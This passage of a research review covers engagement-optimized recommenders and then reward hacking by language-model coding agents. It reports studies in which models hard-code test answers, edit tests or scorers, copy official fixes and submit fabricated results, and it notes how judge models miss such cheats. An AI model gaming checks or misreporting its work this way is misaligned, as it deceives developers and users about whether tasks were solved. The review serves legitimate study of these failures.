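The insult ranks first, even if the user would say afterward that the guide was more worthwhile. If the company cut the weight on replies to 5, the guide would rank first, with a score of 0.85 to the insult's 0.75. The insult ranks first only when the weight is above 7.5.

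The fault in this example lies in what the company chose to predict and how heavily it weighted each prediction. It would remain even if every prediction were exactly right. Better training data can correct some of a reward model's errors, but here it would only make the forecast of who will reply to an insult more accurate.

### When behavior hides preference

A party guest may finish a bowl of potato chips while wishing that someone would take it away. A host who refills the bowl has mistaken the guest's behavior for a preference. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, turned this example into a model of online feeds. They treat each user as two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay, and the model counts only its preferences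 as the user's own. On average,

items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more, and p is the chance that an item draws in the impulsive self. An item is worth v on average while the considered self is interested, and W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The first term in each formula covers the part of the session the user wants, and the second covers the rest, when the user keeps scrolling but gains nothing more.

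If q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1, a feed that never hooks the user's impulsive self (p = 0) produces a session of 10 items with a value of 5 to the user. Raising p to 0.8 lengthens the session to 14 items but cuts its value to 1. At p = 5/6 the session reaches 15 items and its value falls to zero, and above that the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when a platform can change only p, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with zero value.

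Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the platform instead made its content interesting for longer, by raising q to about 0.93, the user would also stay for 14 items, but the session would be worth 7. A company that measures only session length cannot tell the two cases apart.

Tempting content is often also better, so p and v may rise together. If v = 1.5 + 0.4p in the same example, the value rises from 5 to 6 as the session grows from 10 items to 11, then falls to zero as the session approaches 19 items. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in reward models, although here the cause is a conflict within the user.

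The model assumes that the platform wants its users to be better off, so it shows that misreading their behavior can do harm even without a profit motive. It also assumes that users can judge what a visit will be worth to them. People who overestimate this would keep coming back to a feed that made them worse off.

### Recommenders that change what users want

In the potato-chip model, a user's tastes are fixed. A recommender trained for long-term engagement can also increase engagement by shifting those tastes toward ones that are easier to satisfy. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) studied this incentive with simulated users, who gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected the recommender to show them. Users with some tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement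 from them.

The researchers compared a recommender that maximized immediate engagement with one that used reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a series of recommendations. They scored users' choices by the tastes users had at the time, by their original tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
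|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender produced the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the users' original tastes. Training on all three scores largely prevented the shift in tastes but reduced engagement by about 30 percent.

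A company cannot observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from records of past choices. A recommender trained using that model did almost as well on the combined score as one trained on the simulated users. In principle, a company could therefore check a new recommender for unwanted shifts in users' tastes before releasing it.

This kind of gaming would be hard to detect with a survey, because users whose tastes have moved may be sincerely satisfied. The evidence for it is limited. Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they noted that nobody had measured how much manipulation happens in practice. Their "natural" baseline is also debatable, since people do not normally develop their tastes by looking at random posts.

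### What users say about the posts they get

Users may have chosen to follow angry people, so an angry feed does not prove that the ranking is at fault. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many observers had earlier believed that the site's recommendations led viewers to them step by step.

Milli and colleagues designed their audit of Twitter to separate the ranking from such choices. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States and collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each of them, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from, and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

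In the preprint, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report that tweets chosen by the engagement ranking expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological list, and 0.24 more hostility toward the reader's political opponents. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers also felt worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets.

Users rated the engagement-ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement had some value as a proxy. But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. Earlier experiments inside Twitter had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. For political tweets, the ranking therefore seems to have increased engagement while giving users less of what they said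 they wanted.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and they judged tweets one by one, unlike people scrolling through a feed. The audit may also understate the effect, because if users have learned to write the kind of tweets the ranking promotes, the chronological list contains some of those tweets too.

### Whether feeds change attitudes

Showing people angrier posts does not necessarily make them angrier. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra et al., 2023) reports an experiment, run with Meta, that gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. After three months, their political knowledge and affective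 polarization (hostility toward the opposing party) had not changed significantly. Related experiments at Meta that limited reshared posts or showed users less from like-minded sources did not change polarization either.

These results count against the view that engagement ranking is a major cause of political hostility, at least among people who already use these platforms. They are weaker evidence that ranking has no effect, because a chronological feed changes many things at once. It removed some incivility but added untrustworthy content, and the effects of these changes could have offset each other.

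Switching a ranking off may also fail to undo its earlier effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users of X (formerly Twitter) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers suggest that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. Nearly everyone in the Meta experiments had presumably used an algorithmic feed for years, so earlier effects may have persisted there too. Still, switching the algorithm on or off did not change affective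 polarization on X.

Experiments that target hostile posts directly have found small effects on polarization. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users before the 2024 US election. They built a browser extension that used a language model to detect posts expressing hostility toward opponents or support for undemocratic practices. After three days without changes, the extension moved such posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others over the course of a week.

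Participants rated the opposing party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended about 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended about 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey. That survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the study cannot show whether the change in warmth lasted.

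*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension applied one of five alternative rankings to each person's feed or left it unchanged. Across all five, polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-run rise of about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States.

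The effect is barely statistically significant, and polarization was one of ten main outcomes, so the result is weak evidence on its own, though the similar result on X supports it somewhat. The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so a platform that changed its own ranking might see a larger effect.

Neither this experiment nor the one by Gauthier and colleagues found any effect on wellbeing. The 2021 paper's claim that maximizing clicks had made users worse off therefore has less support than its claim that clicks are a poor guide to what users value. But both experiments compared one feed with another and did not test the effect of leaving social media.

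### Other signals and what they cost

The most direct alternative is to ask users. Platforms show some people a question such as "How interested are you in this post?", train a model to predict the answers, and add the prediction to the score. They can treat clicks on a "show less" button in the same way. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop of 18 experts from seven major platforms, who agreed that many platforms already do this and that survey signals can improve user retention. However, people click far more often than they answer surveys, so platforms have much less data on what users say they want.

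Stated preferences are also a proxy. When Milli and colleagues reordered each participant's tweets by survey answers, the top ten tweets became less angry and less partisan. But most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

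Quality signals rely on the judgment of someone other than the user. YouTube, for instance, has promoted sources it considers authoritative. One ranking in Stray and colleagues' experiment added news from 95 outlets chosen for credibility and political balance. This ranking reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations, but users reported worse experiences on the platforms, and their knowledge of the news did not measurably improve.

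Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 90 percent of one party's supporters and 10 percent of the other's like one post, while half of each group likes another. Both posts average 50 percent. A simple bridging rule that uses the lower of the two rates ranks the second post higher, because its lower rate is 50 percent and the first post's is 10. The reward-model ensembles in an earlier section likewise used only the lowest score. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect, Trustworthiness* (2024) notes that X and Polis, a platform for public consultation, have used bridging algorithms with varying success.

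Stray and colleagues tested several versions of bridging. Promoting posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning did not significantly reduce polarization. Promoting these posts and demoting insults and outrage reduced it by 0.042 standard deviations, with no significant decline in users' reported experience.

The measured loss in engagement varies. Users spent substantially less time on Meta's platforms when their feeds were chronological. In the preprint, Piccardi and colleagues found that demoting hostile posts did not significantly change engagement. The final version appeared in *Science* in 2025. According to The Decoder, users with calmer feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw.

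Across the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms do not always have to choose between what is good for society and what is good for business. The figures cover only computer use, so some of the change could come from people switching to or from their phones. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether a different ranking would keep or lose users over several years.

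### When the company wants the proxy

A developer whose reward model overrates bad answers ends up with a worse product, so it has a strong reason to fix the problem. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. A platform that sells advertising has less reason to change a ranking system that optimizes for engagement, because it can sell more advertisements when users spend more time in the feed. If revenue is the company's true objective, engagement may serve it quite well, and the ranking system is doing what the company wants. The system is gaming a proxy only from the point of view of users, who wanted something else from the feed.

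A more robust predictor or a better monitor would therefore help a company that wants to serve its users but has measured the wrong thing, the case Kleinberg and colleagues analyzed. It would do little to change a company that profits from the gap between engagement and its users' interests. Such a company still has some reason to care, since users may eventually quit, and the results on X suggest that its ranking was not even maximizing time spent. But Milli and colleagues found that platforms made only minimal use of stated preferences and still ranked mainly by engagement, so any larger change may have to come from outside the companies.

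### Pressure from European regulators

The European Union has started to apply that pressure through the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create for users. In February 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the law, made a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive. As Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, the Commission objected that features such as infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode". TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, could be fined up to 6 percent of its global turnover. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

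In July the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram. *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission told Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll or risk a fine of up to $12 billion. Removing these features would, in Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, give the considered self more chances to stop, but it would not change what the ranking maximizes.

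A third preliminary finding, in November, dealt more directly with ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* concerns the "rabbit hole effect" of TikTok's recommender system. The Commission was particularly worried about young people and vulnerable adults who repeatedly see content that can harm their mental health. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, welcomed the case but argued that meaningful reform requires binding design rules, because without them companies can respond with quick fixes.

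## Why the gamed proxy moved from reward models to unit tests

Reward models, ratings and engagement counts all depend on how people react to an output. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer instead. Partly because reward models were too easy to game, developers adopted these verifiable rewards to train reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. This removed many of the errors of a learned score. But passing a test is still a proxy for solving the problem, and training reinforces any output that passes.

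### The turn to verifiable rewards

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". The method keeps the objective used for training on human feedback but replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The function may compare a number with a known solution, run code against tests, or check that the output follows a required format. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) describes these rewards as more resistant to hacking than learned ones but not immune, since models had already gamed format checks when the KL penalty was weak.

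*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a January report by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, describes two reasoning models. The company trained the first, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with one reward for correct answers and another for the right format. It avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", and because retraining them would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process. During training, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

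DeepSeek still needed reward models for open-ended requests, such as writing, when it trained the second model, R1. In one run, the score from its helpfulness reward model kept rising while the model being trained got worse at Codeforces programming contests. This is the overoptimization that earlier experiments had measured. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

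DeepSeek's reasoning was sound for the tasks it mainly trained R1 on. Most of the mathematics questions had a short answer that a program could match, and DeepSeek left out proofs because they are hard to check. The contest problems came with hidden tests. R1 also could not use tools, so it could not open a test file or search for a published solution.

Even these rewards were proxies. The training data included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, so a random guess earned full reward 12.5 to 25 percent of the time. Guessing does limited harm, however, because no guess reliably earns the reward, and working out the answer earns it more often.

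R1 had little training on software engineering because the tests took too long to run for large-scale reinforcement learning. Developers have since trained agents that edit files and run commands inside whole software projects, and these agents have many more ways to pass a test.

### The parts of a coding environment

Developers usually build a coding environment from a bug that someone has already fixed. For example, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team that develops the Qwen models starts from a pull request (a proposed change to a shared software project). The team separates the corrected code from the tests that came with it, then restores the project to its state before the fix. They keep the environment only if the tests fail on the broken code and pass on the corrected code.

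The agent receives a task description, typically the original bug report, and the project's repository, which often contains visible tests that the agent can run to check its work. When the agent finishes, a script called the test runner executes hidden tests and turns the results into a score, usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm gets only this score, with no record of how the agent earned it.

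### Where passing and solving come apart

The simplest gap is a test suite that covers too little. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list, and there are three visible tests. This function passes all of them:

```
def median(values):
    if values == [3, 1, 2]: return 2
    if values == [5]: return 5
    if values == [4, 1, 3, 2]: return 2.5
```

Suppose a sorting function returns the right output for the lists in the visible tests and nothing for any other list. If the score depends only on those tests, the function gets the same score as a correct one. An honest attempt that sorts properly but crashes on an empty list also gets that score if no visible test uses an empty list. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls both results silent false positives, because the checker accepts a wrong answer without any sign of an error.

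A hidden test with a fourth list would catch the function above. *X-Coder* (2026) describes a model trained for competitive programming. Its developers read 700 of the model's attempts at contest problems. In 56, the model had written sample inputs and outputs into the program, and in four it had given a constant or trivial guess. Of these 60 programs, 59 failed all the hidden tests, and the one that passed also contained a correct general solution.

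Hidden tests are incomplete too. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves as intended, so tests can only sample its behavior. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write wrong fixes that would still pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. One fix worked normally except when it detected a call from either of two particular test functions. Another applied its correction only to the exact file names used in the test.

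Similar fixes were already in training data. Rajan examined 873 attempts from an open coding agent's training data that passed the tests but differed from the official fix. A reviewing model judged 60 of them wrong. One checked for the random numbers that the test would generate and looked up its answers in a hard-coded table. Passing the tests had determined which attempts went into the data, so the agent learned from these wrong fixes as if they were correct.

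Tests can also check for the wrong thing. The Qwen team found task descriptions that referred to private Slack discussions and tests that expected a typo in the output. A sensible solution fails such a test, so honest work may never earn a reward.

A second gap opens when the agent can change the tests or the test runner. An agent needs permission to edit files to fix a bug, and the same permission covers the grader's files unless the developer separates the grader from the project. The agent can then delete a failing test, change its expected result, or make the program exit early with a code that means success. Better test coverage does not help, because the original tests no longer determine the score.

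The third gap is an answer that the developer has left where the agent can find it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, explains that developers usually copy a project with its full history and reset it to a date before the fix. Git, the standard system for tracking changes to software, keeps later versions in storage even after someone deletes the labels that point to them. An agent may find the official fix in this storage or, if it has internet access, on the project's public page. The resulting code can be entirely correct, and no test can reveal that the agent copied it. Copying may be fine for a user who wants a bug fixed, but it defeats the purpose of training a model to fix new bugs.

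### How training reinforces a cheat

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, has the model attempt each task several times and compares the attempts with one another. An attempt's advantage measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size. When the reward is 1 or 0 and a share p of the attempts pass, Mroueh shows that the formula becomes

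advantage of a pass = √((1 − p)/p)

advantage of a failure = −√(p/(1 − p))

Suppose a model attempts a bug fix eight times. Seven honest attempts fail, and the eighth passes by editing the tests. With a pass rate of p = 1/8, the cheat has an advantage of about +2.65 and each honest failure about −0.38. If half the attempts had passed, each pass would have an advantage of +1. Giving more weight to rare successes helps a model learn from an occasional correct fix, but it reinforces a rare cheat just as strongly.

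Lambert explains that GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every token in an answer. In the example, training therefore reinforces everything the model wrote leading up to its edits to the tests, and discourages even the sound work in the seven failed attempts.

Some developers don't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages in the example would then be +0.875 and −0.125. Lambert notes that this gives less weight to tasks with only a few successes, which can be valuable to learn from. It also shrinks the boost to a rare cheat, but the cheat is still the only attempt that training encourages.

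### Why hard tasks are the worst case

If every attempt in a group fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. So on a hard task the model learns only from its rare passes, and what it learns depends on how it passed. Suppose the model passes by cheating in 2 percent of attempts, however hard the task is. The last column gives the advantage of each pass in a very large group.

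| Honest passes | Cheating passes | Share of passes that are cheats | Advantage of each pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2% | 3% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 2% | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1% | 2% | 67% | 5.7 |
| 0% | 2% | 100% | 7.0 |

In the third row, about 78 percent of groups of eight attempts contain no pass. A pass is twice as likely to come from cheating as from solving the task.

In the idealized version of GRPO with a KL penalty that Mroueh analyzes, each update multiplies the starting model's probability of every passing attempt by the same factor, so cheats and honest solutions keep their original proportions. If training raised the pass rate in the third row from 3 to 90 percent, the model would cheat in 60 percent of attempts and solve the task in 30 percent. It would solve the task far more often than before, but its pass rate would still be three times its real success rate.

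A real network does not adjust each answer independently, so the proportions of cheats and honest solutions can shift. One trick, such as overwriting the test file, may work on thousands of tasks, while each task needs a different honest solution, which would favor cheating. But general programming skill also carries over between tasks and could raise the share of honest solutions.

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, found models gaming the reward when they trained them to write fast programs for graphics chips. The reward depended on whether the model's program gave the same results as a reference program included in the task, and on how fast it ran compared with that program. A model with 7 billion parameters often copied or called the reference program instead of writing its own. According to the paper, when a model cannot produce a correct program, the cheats are likely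 to be the only attempts with a positive reward, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards reinforces them disproportionately. The researchers switched to a stronger model with 32 billion parameters, which cheated more subtly by rewriting the easy parts of a task and leaving the part worth speeding up to the existing library.

Other experiments link cheating to difficulty. *Countdown-Code* (2026) followed four small models through training and found that they began cheating when their true performance leveled off or dropped, with two models in each group. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more at Wordle and two other puzzles as the puzzles got harder. Gui found that coding models' attempts to recover an official fix were concentrated on the hardest problems.

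Harder tasks can also be harder to cheat on. After training, the models in *Countdown-Code* cheated less on LeetCode problems than on an easier benchmark, probably because the cheats were harder to carry out. The constant 2 percent in the table is therefore a simplification, and a hard task with a well-protected grader may produce few passes, whether honest or cheated.

The way developers choose tasks could make the problem worse. Gui selected tasks whose rewards varied most across repeated attempts, because a model learns little from tasks it always passes or always fails. By that measure, a task the model sometimes solves looks the same as one it never solves but sometimes passes by cheating. The Qwen team found that tasks their model never passed were much more likely to have unclear instructions or mismatched tests. Even a very capable model may have no honest way to pass a task with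 such defects.

### Learned and programmed proxies compared

A reward model scores every output, and nearly every score is a little wrong. A policy can collect extra reward in small steps, for example by writing slightly longer or more confident answers. True quality then declines gradually enough that Gao and colleagues could fit smooth curves to it. A pass-or-fail test suite gives no reward to most wrong answers, however long or confident they are. Its errors come from specific gaps, such as an untested input or a test file the agent can edit.

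The reward does not rise as a policy gets closer to a gap in the tests, so blind trial and error may take a long time to find one. But a coding agent can read the visible tests, inspect the test runner and work out what would produce a pass. The first successful cheat earns the full reward, and training can then make that cheat common.

This difference explains why studies of faulty checkers seem to disagree. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models a checker that makes random mistakes and finds that the outcome depends on

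J = share of correct answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

As long as J is above zero, training drives out wrong answers, and errors in the test results mostly just slow the process. A test suite that accepts 95 percent of correct programs and 30 percent of wrong ones has a J of 0.65. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reaches a similarly optimistic conclusion from coding experiments that flipped test results at random, but those experiments did not include persistent blind spots.

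A cheat that always works is a systematic error rather than a random one. For that cheat alone, the formula gives 0.95 − 1, or −0.05. The cheat earns slightly more reward on average than honest solutions, some of which the tests wrongly reject, so training will favor the cheat. The suite's average error rate does not show this. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, similarly concludes that random errors mostly delay learning, while errors that a policy can find and reproduce cause it to stall or collapse. The review cautions that 44 of the 46 training studies it covers used Qwen models, and that most of the tasks were mathematical.

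A KL penalty offers little protection against a cheat the starting model already uses sometimes. If the starting model cheats successfully in 2 percent of attempts, a policy that cheats every time can have a KL divergence from it of log 50, or about 3.9. If the starting model solves the task without cheating in 1 percent of attempts, a policy that always does so has a divergence of at least log 100, or about 4.6. The minimum penalty is therefore slightly lower for cheating. The penalty was also very weak in practice. DeepSeek gave it a weight of 0.001, and Baronio and colleagues set the weight to zero.

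A programmed reward can measure the wrong thing even when it is computed without error. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained models of up to 14 billion parameters on simple grid games, including a version of the boat race. Training raised the visible reward but widened the gap between it and a hidden score for the intended behavior. The models could already earn some reward, and they settled on the strategies that earned it before finding the intended ones.

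Despite these weaknesses, it was reasonable to replace reward models with programs where a program can check the answer. *Checking the Checkers* supports this choice, and the Qwen team considers tests relatively robust, although they cover only a small part of what a user wants. Judging models can assess more of what a user wants but are easier to exploit. When the Qwen team used judging models to score web pages from code and screenshots, the policy learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code.

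The advantage of tests shrinks as agents improve. When Rajan used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, for 22 percent of the tasks it found a fix that passed the tests but behaved differently from the official one. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 58 percent. Rajan had shown both models the tests and told them to look for such fixes, so these figures measure weaknesses in the tests, not how often the models cheat unprompted. Both models faced the same tests, so a suite good enough for training one model may not be good enough for its successor.

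## What coding agents do when tests can be passed without solving the task

Rajan told models to look for ways to cheat, but six studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often agents cheat when nobody asks them to. The rates ranged from zero to 100 percent, depending on the model, the task and what the researchers counted as cheating.

### Research tasks with the scoring code in view

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found models cheating while testing them on software and AI research tasks. It counted a run as reward hacking if the model exploited a bug in the scoring code or got around the task's set-up instead of solving the problem. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) focuses on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. One task asked for a fast program for a graphics chip. o3's program found and returned the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated.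 It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, so it seemed almost infinitely fast. On another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a small set of open-ended AI research problems. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives METR's RE-Bench figure as 30.4 percent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggested that the model cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring function. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the agent ran on different supporting software.

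METR found the RE-Bench cases by inspecting unusually high scores. For HCAST, another model read the transcripts, and people reviewed the ones it flagged. METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model. Both found the same two cases, but the transcript reader found two more that the score check missed, and the score check found one that the transcript reader missed. The true rates may therefore be considerably higher than the reported ones.

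On at least some tasks, o3's cheating was not a misunderstanding. After o3 had planned the graphics-chip cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user intended. The boat in CoastRunners, unlike o3, had no information about what its designers wanted.

People who attempted METR's tasks earned more for higher scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and on rare occasions someone cheated that way.

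### Tests that contradict the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) designed tasks that no agent could pass honestly. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, and changed the tests to contradict the written task. In "one-off" tasks they altered a single expected result, for example by requiring a function that recognizes prime numbers to reject 7. In "conflicting" tasks they kept the original test and added another that required a different result for the same input. They told agents to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop if a test was wrong, so any pass counted as cheating.

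GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off contest problems. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks mostly by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. Some of their programs counted how many times a test had called a function, so that it could return different outputs for the same input. GPT-5 once created an object that compared as equal to any text.

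Some of these passes are less troubling than others. Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed one bug correctly, identified a test that made no sense, reversed it and reported the change in its summary. This violated an explicit instruction, but Gabor and colleagues argue that correcting a faulty test would be desirable if nobody had forbidden it. The high rates for Claude models therefore partly reflect disobedience rather than unsolved work presented as solved.

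### Held-out tests and judging models

Most real tasks have an honest solution, so researchers need another way to recognize cheating. Gabor and colleagues compared held-out tests with judging models on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. They secretly held back 30 percent of the tests, up to ten per problem, and let agents read and edit the rest. They counted it as reward hacking if an agent wrote test answers into its program or altered the testing procedure. They put "heuristic" solutions in a separate category, such as a program that worked out the answer for small inputs and printed 0 for all large ones.

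On the 145 problems with sound tests, reward hacking was rare. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did it once and Claude Sonnet 4 did it three times, but Claude also submitted heuristic solutions to about a fifth of the problems. On the other nine problems, where the tests rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement, GPT-5 hard-coded answers four times, Claude three times and Gemini twice.

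Held-out tests did not reliably identify cheats. Of the fourteen programs that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, seven were cheats, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones. GPT-5 did better as a judge. On the problems with sound tests, it wrongly flagged one submission and missed no known cheat. However, that comparison included only 12 confirmed cases, and the researchers assumed that most submissions that no method had flagged were honest.

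Models used as judges catch fewer cheats in larger programs. In *ImpossibleBench*, two Claude models caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on contest problems but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench. One agent changed a correct fix to satisfy a wrong test and said the change was for backward compatibility, and the judge accepted that explanation.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, relied on held-out tests for much longer work. They gave agents 30 systems to build from written specifications, ranging from a reader for a common data format, about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combined features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test would require both in one query.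 The measure is

reward hacking gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap widened as programs got larger. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The worst gap was 21 points on systems under 10,000 lines and 100 points on systems over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, since some short programs have features that are hard to combine. More rounds of revision did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

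One agent plainly cheated by submitting a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Many other gaps came from features that worked separately but failed together. Zhao and colleagues count these as reward hacking because the specification required the features to work together, but an honest programmer who made mistakes in connecting them would produce the same gap. SpecBench therefore measures how much a passing test report overstates the software's quality. That overstatement matters to users whatever its cause, but it doesn't show how often agents deliberately cheat.

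### Difficulty, length and visible scoring

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) varied task difficulty while leaving the opportunities to cheat unchanged. Its tasks, such as preparing data and training a model on it or tracing a fault through server logs, are solvable but offer tempting shortcuts. A run counts as cheating, even if its answer is correct, when its records show any of six kinds of behavior, including reading the grader's private files, altering the scoring code and skipping required steps. In one run, o3 was supposed to search a large log for certain records, but it found an index belonging to the grader and copied the answers. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, worked out that the program would never open the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

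The harder versions had more data, stricter limits and additional hidden checks. An honest solution took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12. The cheating rate rose for all 13 models tested, including these five.

| Model | Tasks solved | Cheating, standard tasks | Cheating, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
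| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the most honest models are too small to be individually significant, but a rise in every model is unlikely to be chance. This is good evidence that difficulty itself makes models more likely to cheat, so a model that didn't cheat on an easy test may still cheat on a hard one.

Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven steps, and the measured rate of cheating jumped at the fifth step. Length alone would produce a steady rise, because each added step gives the agent another chance to cheat. For example, an agent that cheated on 2 percent of steps would cheat at least once in about 13 percent of seven-step chains. Thaman points out that the fifth step was the first graded on hidden data, so the agent could no longer check its own work. The jump may therefore come more from uncertainty about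 the result than from length.

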